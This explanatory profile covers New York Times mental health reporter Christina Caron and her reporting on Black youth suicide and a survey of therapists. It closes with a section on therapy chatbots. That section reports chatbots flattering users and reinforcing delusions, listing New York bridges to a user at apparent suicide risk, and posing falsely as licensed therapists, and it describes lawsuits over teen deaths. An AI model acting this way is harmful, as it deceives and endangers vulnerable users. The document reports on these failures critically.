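# Christina Caron: New York Times reporter on mental health and wellbeing

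## Her career before and at The New York Times

Christina Caron has covered mental health for The New York Times as a reporter for Well, its personal health section. Before that, she was a copy editor, general assignment reporter and parenting reporter at the Times. She has also worked in cancer research and spent ten years in broadcast news.

That outline comes from the National Press Foundation's *Christina Caron*, a one-paragraph biography. The foundation, an American body that gives prizes to journalists, published it to go with her 2021 award for mental health reporting. It is a good source for what she has done, but the only date it gives is the year of the award. A few more dates come from a 2017 news story, a New York radio station's listings, and the Times's own notices about its staff.

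### Before the Times

Caron attended Mount Holyoke College, a women's college in Massachusetts, and earned a master's degree from the Missouri School of Journalism. The foundation doesn't give years for either or say what she studied as an undergraduate.

She also worked as a clinical research coordinator at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a cancer hospital and research centre in Boston. Coordinators run studies on patients day to day, while a senior doctor or scientist usually designs the study and is responsible for it. They find patients who meet the entry criteria, take them through the consent forms, schedule their visits and tests, and keep records that others can check.

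The foundation mentions the job in half a sentence, without saying how long Caron held it or whether it came before or after journalism school. It may have helped prepare her for health reporting, where much of the work is figuring out what researchers did in a study and who took part.

Caron spent most of her decade in broadcast news as an online editor, which is mainly desk work. An online editor at a broadcaster edits the written versions of the day's stories for the website, writes their headlines and updates them as the news changes. So Caron probably had long practice in written news when she joined the Times. The foundation does not name the broadcasters or give the years she worked for them. She was writing for the Times by August 2017, so if the ten years were continuous and came before her work there, they began no later than 2007.

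### The copy desk and general news

The foundation lists her earlier Times posts as parenting reporter, general assignment reporter and copy editor. The list appears to start with the most recent post, and the few pieces of her work that can be dated fit that order, but the foundation does not state it.

Copy editors check and correct stories before publication. *Eric David Dyer* (2015), Arkansas Online's profile of the man who then ran the copy desk for the Times's metropolitan section, gives a fair idea of the work. A story went first to the reporter's immediate editor, then to at least one of the 18 copy editors and web producers under Dyer, and in most cases to Dyer himself. They fixed spelling and grammar, applied the newspaper's rules on wording (changing "cop" to "police officer", for example), chased missing information, flagged facts that looked wrong and wrote headlines. When a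 story relied on an anonymous source, Dyer had to decide whether the source's information was worth the suspicion it would raise in readers.

Dyer's desk was one of several, and there is no evidence that Caron worked on it. Editing "doesn't come with bylines", as the Arkansas Online profile put it, so Caron's time as a copy editor left almost no public record, and readers can't tell which Times stories she edited.

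If the order suggested above is right, Caron next became a general assignment reporter, and her work began to carry her name. Most reporters have a beat, a subject they cover regularly, such as courts or schools, but a general assignment reporter covers whatever news comes up that day. When the Times gave Isabella Kwai such a job, Talking Biz News listed her duties as social media trends, international spot news (events reported as they happen), overnight news from the United States and live coverage of extreme weather. Kwai worked on a breaking news team in London, and Caron's duties may have differed, but this range of subjects is typical.

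On Saturday, 12 August 2017, Heather Heyer, 32, died at a counter-protest against a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Police identified her the next day, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *A Look Into The Life Of Charlottesville Victim Heather Heyer* (2017). Caron's *Heather Heyer, Charlottesville Victim, Is Recalled as ‘a Strong Woman’* (2017) opens with friends' memories of Heyer as someone who spoke up for people with little power and often cried over injustice. The article dates the rally only as "on Saturday", as newspapers do for events of the past few days, so Caron must have worked fast, and with people who had just lost a friend.

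The story shows that Caron was reporting for the Times under her own name by mid-August 2017, but not when she joined. It also does not quite prove that she was already a general assignment reporter, because a byline does not give a job title and people in other newsroom jobs sometimes write articles.

### Parenting

Her third post was part of a business experiment, a standalone parenting product that the Times announced in May 2018. It would be the company's third such product, after Cooking and Crosswords. According to the journalism institute Poynter (2018), a team considered 15 or 20 possible subjects in the autumn of 2017, senior leaders approved parenting in January, and hiring began in February.

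The Times wanted the product to bring in subscriptions. Cooking and Crosswords each cost less than half as much as a main Times subscription, and together they had brought in 40,000 of the company's 139,000 new digital subscriptions in the first three months of 2018. Parents were also younger than the average subscriber, and some of them might later subscribe to the full newspaper. Alex MacCallum, who ran new products at the Times, told Poynter that parents wanted "trust and authority". The product had to be something they would keep coming back to and pay for.

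That goal favours articles that help readers do something, such as settle a child at night or choose a doctor. A parent is more likely to pay for help with a problem at home than for another account of the day's events. Journalists call this kind of reporting service journalism. The reporter still interviews experts and reads research, but starts from a question that a reader already has.

Caron was not among the five people who led the product at its start. The plan was to have something ready by the beginning of 2019, so she most likely became a parenting reporter in 2018 or 2019. The best evidence for the later end of that range is WNYC's *Christina Caron*, the New York public radio station's page of her appearances. It lists her on air on 19 December 2019, discussing whether it is ever acceptable to discipline someone else's child. The segment's title narrowed this to relatives' children.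 The listing does not give her job, but the subject is plainly one for a parenting reporter.

According to Editor & Publisher's *A new role for Jessica Grose at The New York Times*, a staff notice from the newspaper, Grose joined in 2018 as founding editor of Parenting, and the section became part of Well two years later, in about 2020.

The merger may explain Caron's own move. At least one colleague, Dani Blum, took the same path. Blum joined Parenting as a news assistant in 2019, was there when it became part of Well, and went on to report on health, according to the Times's account in Editor & Publisher, *New roles for Dani Blum and Alisha Haridasani Gupta*. If Caron was still on the parenting staff in 2020, she could have joined Well through the merger, without applying for a new job. No source confirms this, but it fits the dates and would make her change of subject less abrupt than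 her job titles suggest.

### Well

Talking Biz News carried a description of Well as the "consumer health section" of the Times, meaning it is mainly for people looking after their own health rather than for doctors or hospital managers. Tara Parker-Pope was its founding editor. By the time Grose left for the Opinion section, Lori Leibovich was in charge and Well was growing quickly. The Times promised more "science-backed service and enterprise reporting", along with first-person stories. Enterprise reporting means stories that journalists find and develop themselves, without waiting for an event or announcement.

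The date Caron joined Well is uncertain by a year or more. On 4 January 2021 she was on WNYC again, explaining why people who set smaller New Year's resolutions are more likely to keep them. The topic has nothing to do with children, but the station introduced her only as being from the Times, and Parenting was already part of Well by then. The Center for Health Journalism's *2021 National Fellows* lists her 2021 reporting fellowship for a project on racism and the mental health of Black and Latino children, which would have suited either a parenting reporter or a Well reporter. The National Press Foundation later provided firmer evidence when it announced her 2021 award and called her a Well reporter.

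The foundation described her beat at Well as mental health and "the intersection of culture and health care". The second part is vague, but it presumably covers how people's backgrounds and communities affect the care they seek and get.

Caron shared the subject of mental health with other writers at Well. Blum covered news and trends, but by the time of her promotion she had also written about panic attacks, new therapies for trauma, and people with A.D.H.D. who went through withdrawal during a shortage of the drug Adderall. Alisha Haridasani Gupta, who mainly covered women's health and inequity in health care, had written about cultural bereavement, the grief of people cut off from the culture they grew up in.

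The Times worked with the magazine Psychology Today to survey 1,320 therapists across the United States. Caron shared the byline on the resulting article with Parker-Pope and Mónica Cordero Sancho. The National Press Foundation's announcement does not separate her contribution from theirs, so the article can be counted among her work, but she should not be credited alone with the idea or the survey.

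In her third WNYC appearance, on 4 April 2022, Caron discussed how to find the right therapist as part of the station's series "Taking Care of You in 2022". The segment was service journalism, and it answered a practical question, as had her two earlier ones, about other people's children and about resolutions. Her job title had changed since she first appeared, but her approach on the radio seems to have changed much less.

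The April 2022 listing is also the most recent dated evidence in these sources that she worked at the Times. It describes her as a New York Times reporter and doesn't mention Well. The foundation's biography uses the present tense to place her at Well, but it describes her position at the time of the 2021 award. Neither source shows whether she still holds the post in December 2026.

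## How she reports on mental health and suicide

The Times published Caron's "Why Are More Black Kids Suicidal? A Search for Answers" on 18 November 2021, according to *McSilver Executive Director Interviewed by NY Times about Black Youth Suicide* (2021), a notice from New York University's McSilver institute, whose director she interviewed. The article was her project for the Center for Health Journalism's National Fellowship, and she later wrote an essay for the centre about reporting it. The main studies she relied on are public too, so readers can check much more of this article than of most newspaper stories.

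In *Pushing past the stigma*, Caron cites two statistics that drew her to the subject. Self-reported suicide attempts among Black teenagers had risen by nearly 80% in almost three decades, more than in any other racial or ethnic group. Among children aged 5 to 12, the suicide rate was nearly twice as high for Black children as for white children. She wanted to know why. The first statistic counts attempts that teenagers survived and reported in a survey, while the second counts deaths.

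### The rise in attempts

The figure for attempts comes from Xiao, Cerel and Mann (2021). *Temporal Trends in Suicidal Ideation and Attempts Among US Adolescents* pooled 183,563 students' answers to the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, an anonymous questionnaire that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives to a national sample of high school students every two years. The share of Black students who reported attempting suicide at least once in the past 12 months was 79.7% higher in 2019 than in 1991.

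That is a relative rise. *Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors Among High School Students* (Ivey-Stephenson, Demissie and colleagues, 2020), a CDC report, put the absolute level in 2019 at 11.8% of Black students and 7.9% of white students. The relative rise implies a level of about 6.6% for Black students in 1991, roughly five fewer students in every hundred than in 2019.

The 80% figure also depends heavily on the first and last survey years. When Xiao and colleagues fitted a trend through all the surveys, attempts by Black students rose by an average of only 0.6% a year, with a margin of error that included no change. Compounded over 28 years, that is a rise of about 18%.

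Caron wrote in the article that suicide attempts rose nearly 80% among Black adolescents while their prevalence "did not change significantly" in other groups. The figure for Black teenagers comes from comparing the first and last surveys, but the claim about other groups comes from the trend test. On that test, the change among Black teenagers wasn't significant either, and attempts by Hispanic teenagers fell. Between the first and last surveys, attempts also rose 70% among Native American teenagers and 17.8% among white teenagers.

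Caron stayed close to her source here. Xiao and colleagues also stress the 79.7% figure and describe the increase as rapid. They found that the trend among Black teenagers differed from the trends among white and Hispanic teenagers, so the contrast has some basis. Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues provide firmer evidence of a recent rise. They found that the share of Black students who had attempted suicide rose significantly between 2009 and 2019, from 7.9% to 11.8%, but the share of white students also rose significantly, from 5.0% to 7.9%.

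### Deaths among younger children

The comparison of children aged 5 to 12 comes from *Age-Related Racial Disparity in Suicide Rates Among US Youths* (Bridge, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018), which covers deaths recorded as suicide from 2001 to 2015. The rate for Black children was 1.82 times the rate for white children. Both rates were very low, and the pattern reversed at age 13.

| Age | Black youths, deaths per million a year | White youths, deaths per million a year |
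|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 4.68 | 1.68 |
| 11 | 9.93 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 12.57 | 9.86 |
| 13 | 16.16 | 20.37 |
| 15 | 24.25 | 51.48 |
| 17 | 41.13 | 83.39 |

This count included 303 Black children under 13 over fifteen years, or about 20 a year. Before giving the ratio in her article, Caron says that the rate was low, but she leaves this out of her essay. The gap the ratio describes was no wider in the second half of the period than in the first.

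For older age groups, she reported that the suicide rate rose from 2013 to 2019, by 47% among Black boys and men aged 15 to 24 and by 59% among Black girls and women of the same age. Later data suggest that the change was lasting. Stone, Cammack and Carbone (2025), in *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*, found that the rate among Black people aged 10 to 24 rose from 8.2 per 100,000 in 2018 to 10.7 in 2023. Among white people of that age it fell from 12.9 to 10.9, leaving the two rates almost equal.

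### Finding people who would talk

Earlier in 2021, Caron had reported on young children who ended up in emergency rooms during mental health crises. She found families for that story without much difficulty, and everyone who agreed to talk was white. For the fellowship project, she interviewed more than a dozen experts. Researchers and people in suicide prevention repeatedly told her that the families they knew would not speak to her, even anonymously.

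Caron could have relied on experts and statistics for the article, as she says many journalists had done, but she kept looking for young Black people who would describe their own problems and how they had sought help.

A parent and community advocate in Boston asked whether Caron would pay the people she interviewed, and what they would get out of it. Caron thought it was a great question. She explained that the Times does not pay sources, that some people talk about painful experiences to help others feel less alone, and that she was taking care to get the story right. She then answered all the woman's other questions, until it felt "as though I was the one being interviewed". Ten days later the advocate texted that she had found someone, and she soon found another person. Caron wrote to both and one replied. He appears in the article as Joe, the young man whose story opens it.

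She found Denise, a 19-year-old high school student, by contacting people in Cleveland, where 18% of high school students had reported attempting suicide in the previous year, about twice the national rate. Jordan Burnham, who survived an attempt at 18 and now speaks in schools, answered her on Twitter. A previous interviewee introduced her to Kathy Williams, whose teenage son died by suicide in 1996.

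Caron identifies Joe and Denise only by their middle names, and tells readers so. This protects them from strangers and casual web searches, but probably not from people who know them well, because she also gives their ages, their cities and details of their families. She uses full names for Burnham and Williams, who already spoke publicly about suicide.

Caron found people through advocates and prevention work, which affected the stories they had to tell. Joe, Denise and Burnham had all survived a crisis and were willing to discuss it. Readers hear little from anyone who tried treatment and found it didn't help.

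In the version that the Center for Health Journalism republished, *Why are more Black kids suicidal?*, Caron uses these accounts to explain research. One study found that Black teenagers were more likely than white teenagers to report a suicide attempt without having first had suicidal thoughts or plans. Screening questionnaires usually ask about thoughts and plans, so they might miss some people at risk. Burnham told her that if someone had asked him on the day of his attempt whether he was planning to kill himself, he would have said no.

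Her sources give several answers to the question in her headline, including racism, neighbourhood violence, poverty, family conflict, and shame about depression, and she doesn't choose among them. Some also describe a shortage of Black clinicians. In 2015, 4% of American psychologists were Black, compared with 13% of the population. Dr. Kali Cyrus, a psychiatrist, told her that many Black families discourage talking about private matters with outsiders. That reluctance helps explain why treatment goes unused, and it was also why Caron had so much trouble finding people to interview.

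### The rules on covering suicide

Caron took her rules from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP), a charity, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). This kind of advice, called safe-reporting guidance, aims to keep coverage from adding to harm or stigma. The rules she describes are close to those in an older one-page AFSP sheet, *Top 10 Tips for Reporting on Suicide*.

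The first rule in her essay is that reporters should avoid "committed suicide", because people commit crimes and the phrase blames the person who died. The foundation prefers "died by suicide" or "took his/her life", and Caron uses both in the article.

Reporters should also not present a single event, such as a divorce or a lost job, as the cause of a suicide. HHS's *What does "suicide contagion" mean* warns against "oversimplified explanations" because many factors contribute to suicide. The AFSP adds that naming one cause makes suicide look like the direct result of circumstances, and therefore impossible to prevent. Caron mostly follows this advice. Joe, for example, talks about violence near his home, his brother's injury and classmates who mocked his weight. She comes closest to breaking the rule when she briefly mentions a ten-year-old girl's death and describes only one difficulty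 in the child's life, racist bullying, as reported by the parents.

The rule against detailed descriptions of method is meant to prevent imitation. In the article, Caron follows it less strictly than some of the guidance recommends. She names the method in two survivors' accounts, and in one she adds details of the place and the injuries. The passages are short and don't glamorise what happened, and the details of the injuries may even discourage imitation. HHS objects to "detailed descriptions", which leaves room for a brief mention, but AFSP, in its sheet, tells reporters to leave out details of the method.

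Every story should include helpline information so that readers in distress can find help right away. Caron's article ends with two helplines and a link to the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention. The national number has since changed to 988, which people in the United States can call or text.

Finally, reporters should make clear that suicide is preventable. Caron calls this a priority, and it shaped the structure of her article. She opens with Joe at 17, when he wanted to die, and closes with him at 25, after therapy, saying that he loves who he is.

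The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's current list, *Ethical reporting guidelines for media*, is longer and includes rules that would have been harder for her to meet. It advises keeping the word "suicide" out of headlines, and hers contains "suicidal". It also recommends waiting before interviewing people who have attempted suicide. Joe and Burnham spoke years afterwards, but Denise had gone to hospital only that September. Caron doesn't describe an attempt by Denise, so the rule may not strictly apply, but it exists because people need time before they can tell such a story on their own terms, and that reason applies to Denise too.

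### How good is the evidence for contagion?

Most of these rules are based on the idea that suicide can spread through exposure to other suicides, which researchers call contagion. *The Contagion of Suicidal Behavior* (Gould and Lake, 2013) cites research on suicide clusters and media reports. Readers of these reports may identify with the person who died, come to see suicide as a normal response to trouble, or think of a particular method.

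The best-known estimate comes from a meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, which pooled the results of earlier studies. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* reports its finding that, across 31 studies, suicides rose by 13% after extensive coverage of a death, and suicides by the same method rose by 30% when reports named the method. In South Korea, Ha and Yang (2021) found in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* that suicides rose by 16.4% within a day of reports on celebrity suicides.

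The most serious objection is about how researchers choose which deaths to study. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* points out that earlier work looked at single cases or cases the researchers had picked themselves, often without giving their criteria. If they picked deaths that seemed to have had an effect, the average effect they found would be too high. The paper also cites a review of ten studies that found no direct evidence of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones.

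There is some evidence that changing the coverage helps. Journalists in Vienna reported dramatically on suicides in the city's subway from 1984 until a campaign in 1987 urged them to stop. According to *Reporting On Suicide*, a set of recommendations for the media, subway suicides and attempts fell by more than 80% in the next six months. A before-and-after comparison in one city can't rule out other causes.

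Little of this evidence concerns an article like Caron's. The 13% estimate is for celebrity deaths, while she was writing about a public health problem, and most of the people in her article had survived. The case for avoiding details of method is good, because a story loses very little without them and the 30% figure directly supports leaving them out. The case for saying less about suicide in general is much weaker. RTDNA's *Reporting on Suicide*, guidance from an association of broadcast journalists, warns that silence can keep communities from noticing a problem and finding resources to deal with it. Many families would not talk to Caron, so she had reason to worry about silence.

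### The survey of therapists

Psychology Today sent its professional members the questions for the survey of 1,320 therapists, which the Times published in December 2021. Replies came from every state, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, according to a passage from the article quoted in The Deacon's Bench blog post *There is an overwhelming sense of malaise and fatigue*.

General anxiety and depression were the most common reasons for seeking help, and family and relationship problems came up often. One in four therapists listed suicidal thoughts among their clients' top reasons, as quoted in another blog post, Hot Air's *Every available time slot I can offer is filled* (2021). This figure is a share of therapists, so it doesn't show how many clients were suicidal. Some therapists were more hopeful, mentioning online appointments and less stigma around therapy, but most described a growing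 crisis.

The sample was large but not random. It left out therapists who don't belong to Psychology Today, and those with full waiting lists or strong feelings may have been more willing to reply. Therapists also couldn't say much about people who never reached a therapist, including families like those Caron had struggled to interview. The survey is better evidence of what therapists were hearing than of how common any condition was.

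Its main finding does have other support. Two months earlier, psychologists surveyed by the American Psychological Association reported a large increase in demand for treatment of anxiety and depression, and many had longer waiting lists than before the pandemic (Medical Xpress, *Demand for mental health treatment continues to increase, say psychologists*, 2021).

### The Mattingly Award

Both projects counted towards the Carolyn C. Mattingly Award, which the National Press Foundation gave Caron for her 2021 coverage of mental health during the pandemic, particularly among Black teenagers. The $10,000 prize commemorates Mattingly, a Maryland philanthropist and activist who died in 2014. The judges were Laura Trujillo of USA Today, Steven Petrow, a longtime Washington Post contributor, and Kari Cobham, who had worked on the Carter Center's fellowships for mental health journalists.

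They called her stories on Black youth suicide "crucial information for a historically excluded group", in which stigma often keeps people from getting help. They also praised the Times for surveying therapists about what their patients were telling them.

In its announcement, the foundation credits Caron with reporting that suicide attempts among Black girls aged 12 to 14 had risen sixfold. It gives no source for that figure, which does not appear in "Why Are More Black Kids Suicidal?" The closest figure in the article is the rate of suicide deaths among Black girls, which rose by an average of 6.6% a year from 2003 to 2017. That compounds to nearly two and a half times the starting rate.

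Cobham praised Caron and her colleagues, saying their Times stories used appropriate language about suicide and told parents and others where to seek help.

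## Chatbots and AI companions in her beat

There is no confirmed article by Caron about therapy chatbots, AI companions or AI advice. She may still have written one, since newspapers that reprint Times stories often omit the author's name, and a mental health reporter would have had trouble avoiding the subject by 2025. Without an article under her byline, her opinion of chatbots is unknown, and it can't be inferred from her earlier work on therapy and suicide.

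Several of her colleagues have covered the subject. In *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025), Kashmir Hill wrote about a woman called Ayrin, who opened a ChatGPT account after watching videos of someone asking it to play a neglectful boyfriend. Ellen Barry reported on therapists' response to chatbots in early 2025, in a story that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald also ran as *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders*. The Times has also profiled Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old who lives alone in Washington state, as an example of someone attached to an AI companion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy* (2026).

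There is no reason to credit Caron with "Are A.I. Therapy Chatbots Safe to Use?", which The Times published in its Technology section on 6 November 2025. Readers could mistake it for hers more easily than any other article because its headline is the sort of practical question that Well answers. The author is not named in a 2025 notice from Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine, whose researcher the article quotes, or in the reprint by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *Are AI therapy chatbots safe to use?* (2025).

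### Why people ask chatbots for help

Therapists in the 2021 survey that Caron helped report said they already had more demand than they could meet. Tom Insel, a psychiatrist who used to run the US National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News for *Your New Therapist* that most people who need care don't get it. Among those who do, he said, 40% get "minimally acceptable" care.

Therapy is also expensive. It can cost hundreds of dollars an hour without insurance, while one of the higher-priced apps KFF Health News found charged $690 a year. Even people with insurance can lose their therapist because of the cost. Kristen Johansson turned to ChatGPT after her share of the bill rose from $30 to $275 a session, according to WBHM's public radio story *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health*.

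In a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, roughly 30% of people aged 18 to 29 said they had consulted a chatbot about their mental or emotional health in the previous year. Adults without health insurance reported using AI tools at about double the rate of those who had it. Nearly 60% of the adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a professional, but that figure doesn't show how many of them would have seen one if chatbots didn't exist.

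Insel also said that OpenAI engineers had told him that 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users, or 40 to 80 million people, relied on it for mental health support. The estimate is second-hand, and "relied on" could include anything from nightly conversations to occasional complaints about work.

Some people confide in chatbots for reasons other than price and waiting lists. Vince Lahey, a chatbot user in Arizona, told KFF Health News that he shared more secrets with chatbots than with his therapist, because "I don't care about their perception of me." The reporter of the WBHM story calls her human therapist wonderful but held things back from her for fear of seeming needy, and told them instead to a chatbot she had named Alice. In 2021, Caron encountered similar reluctance among the families she approached.

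AI companions attract people who may not be looking for treatment. In a 2025 report by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of technology, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, and about half used one at least a few times a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Ari Schlesinger, a computer scientist at the University of Georgia, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that people had found "an incredibly easy, seemingly zero-conflict, low-friction way to meet our needs", but many clinicians think the lack of conflict is the problem.

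### What clinicians object to

Chatbots that imitate therapists have existed for about sixty years. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built Eliza, a program that rephrased whatever people typed as a question. He was surprised that they confided in it. Woebot, which Stanford psychologists and AI researchers launched in 2017, used scripted replies based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment that teaches people to test and change unhelpful thoughts. More than 1.5 million people used it before it closed in 2025, partly because of regulatory difficulties.

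A scripted program can only give replies that somebody wrote and checked. ChatGPT and most newer chatbots run on large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and compose each reply as they go, so nobody has approved it in advance. These replies tend to agree with the user. Insel attributes this to developers building the models to give people what they are looking for, which makes them good at affirming feelings, as a friend might. He told Chatterjee (2026), in *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients*, that therapy is there "to help you change and to challenge you".

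Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association (APA), gave the example of someone who is unhappy with a spouse, complains to a chatbot, feels better, and never has the difficult conversation with the spouse. The chatbot's replies might all be kind and sensible without improving the marriage. A therapist who noticed the pattern would try to help the client have that conversation safely.

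Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, made a harsher version of the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, in early 2025. Barry's article describes his presentation, in which he cited two teenagers who had used Character.AI, an app where people create and talk to fictional characters, some of which claimed to be psychologists or licensed therapists. He said the characters had encouraged dangerous beliefs, and that a human therapist who gave the same answers could lose their licence.

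Some users find chatbots less agreeable. Lahey said his chatbots sometimes berate him. Brittany Bucicchia, a Georgia woman who used a therapy chatbot called Ash after a stay in a mental health facility, told the Times that "it challenged me". Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, trained it on thousands of conversations between therapists and patients, and its staff rated replies and rewrote some of the bad ones. So developers can train a chatbot to push back at least some of the time.

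Users can also ask a chatbot for criticism. The WBHM reporter told Alice to call her out when she was kidding herself, and Alice agreed. This is not very reassuring, because a user who has to ask to be challenged can also withdraw the request, probably just when a challenge would be useful.

Companies that sell AI companions have less reason to fix this. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that the more attached people are to a chatbot, the more likely they are to stay, pay and come back every day. Some users report grief when a paywall or feature change takes their companion away.

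### The Therabot trial

The best evidence that a therapy chatbot can help comes from a trial of Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College spent more than six years developing. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Both groups answered questionnaires about their symptoms after four and eight weeks.

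Among Therabot users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the group at risk of eating disorders. These are before-and-after figures, and people on the waiting list improved too. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the average fell by 6.1 points in four weeks for Therabot users and by 2.6 for people on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is a better estimate of Therabot's effect than the 51%, and it is still substantial for a month with an app.

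A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, though. People on it know they are getting nothing yet, while people with a new app expect to feel better and have something to do about their problems. The trial can't separate those effects from the effects of the therapy, and it didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations so they could step in, which makes the trial a poor guide to how safe Therabot would be without supervision.

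Nicholas Jacobson, one of the psychologists who ran the project, told the Times that the evidence for Therabot's effectiveness was "strong", but The Star reported that his team did not think it was ready for widespread use. Charlotte Blease, who specialises in trials of digital health products at Uppsala University in Sweden, told KFF Health News that there was no good evidence that chatbots work. That claim is about right for the products people can download, but too sweeping for Therabot.

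Slingshot, for instance, had not tested Ash in a clinical trial by November 2025. At a hearing that month before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, the company cited a study in which more than 70% of users said that Ash made them less lonely and more socially connected. The study had no comparison group, so that figure gives little indication of what would have happened without the app. Slingshot had stopped marketing Ash as a therapy chatbot two months before the hearing and now promotes it for "mental health and emotional well-being".

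In an advisory the same month, the American Psychological Association (2025) warned that general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI had little or no evidence behind them and were not created to deliver mental health care. Therabot's results don't carry over to these chatbots, because the trial tested only one carefully built program.

### Evidence of harm

Jared Moore, a researcher who tested whether language models could replace therapists, described his results on WNYC's *The Future of Using AI for Therapy*. The models' replies stigmatised several mental health conditions and often went against clinical guidance. In one test, a user said that they had just lost their job and then asked about tall bridges in New York. Listing bridges is the wrong answer because the question suggests a possible suicide risk, which a therapist would recognise.

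Tests like this show that a model can fail, but not how often people in real danger get such a reply or what they do next. Their results also go out of date quickly. Moore was describing ChatGPT as it was in April 2025, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since. OpenAI's data suggest that the newer models are safer, but some outside research suggests otherwise, according to KFF Health News.

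The cases that have attracted the most attention involve deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI character that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, spent many hours discussing suicide with ChatGPT before his death. Both families sued. OpenAI has denied in court that its product caused self-harm, and in one case argued that the user had misused ChatGPT by getting it to discuss suicide.

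Chat logs can show in detail what a chatbot told someone, which is more than investigators usually know about a person's last conversations, but not what would have happened otherwise. If tens of millions of people use chatbots for emotional support, some of them will die by suicide even if chatbots do no harm, and a list of lawsuits doesn't provide a rate for comparison. Lawsuits also encourage the single-cause explanations that safe-reporting guidance warns against. These limits don't excuse the companies, because a reply that encourages a suicidal teenager is a serious failure even if he had many other troubles.

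In a March 2026 opinion essay in The New York Times, two clinicians, Divya Saini and Natasha Bailen, also described patients whose delusions got worse. Their false beliefs, such as the belief that someone was watching them, became more rigid after hours of conversation with a chatbot. The chatbots often treated the belief as a plausible idea to explore. More often, Saini and Bailen wrote, the effect was subtler, and people began seeking reassurance or going over the same worries without noticing.

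Researchers at Columbia University doubt that chatbots can cause psychosis by themselves and suspect that the reported breakdowns involved people already close to serious mental illness, according to Columbia Magazine in July 2026. This would still matter a great deal, since more than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder every year. The magazine also describes an MIT study in which people who relied on voice chatbots for companionship ended up lonelier, the opposite of what Slingshot reported for Ash. Both results could be right, because the products and users were different. Nobody yet has long-term data on the psychological harms of AI companions.

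### Where things stood in 2026

About half of American adults now use chatbots for some purpose, and most psychologists say they have patients who use them alongside or instead of therapy, according to Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026).

Regulation has not kept up. KFF Health News found some 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026, 15 of them listed as suitable for four-year-olds. Several had privacy policies that contradicted their App Store pages on data sharing. "Therapy is not a legally protected term," Wright said, so anyone can claim to offer it. Nevada, Illinois and California have passed laws against presenting chatbots as therapists, but a company can often get around a rule about names by calling its app something else, as Slingshot's change of marketing suggests. Blease blames the shortage of good trials on the FDA's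 failure to tell developers how to test their products. The government says companies must already show reasonable assurance that such products are safe and effective before selling them.

The courts may move faster. At least a dozen lawsuits accuse OpenAI of causing deaths or serious harm, and Google and Character.AI have been settling others. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI argue that its safeguards are inadequate, according to KFF Health News. The company says it works on them with mental health experts and that they include referring users to the 988 helpline.

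Shaddy Saba of New York University and his co-authors argued in JAMA Psychiatry that therapists should routinely ask patients whether they use AI for emotional support, just as they ask about sleep, exercise and alcohol. Patients' conversations with chatbots could show what is troubling them, and therapists could explain what chatbots are bad at.

The death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, is a good reason to ask people whether they confide in chatbots. She had a therapist, close parents and a best friend, but told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, as Chatterjee reported in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Someone who hides such thoughts from a therapist might also hide their chatbot use. A direct question about suicide can fail too, as Jordan Burnham's account to Caron showed, but "Do you ever talk to ChatGPT about how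 you're feeling?" is much easier to answer honestly.
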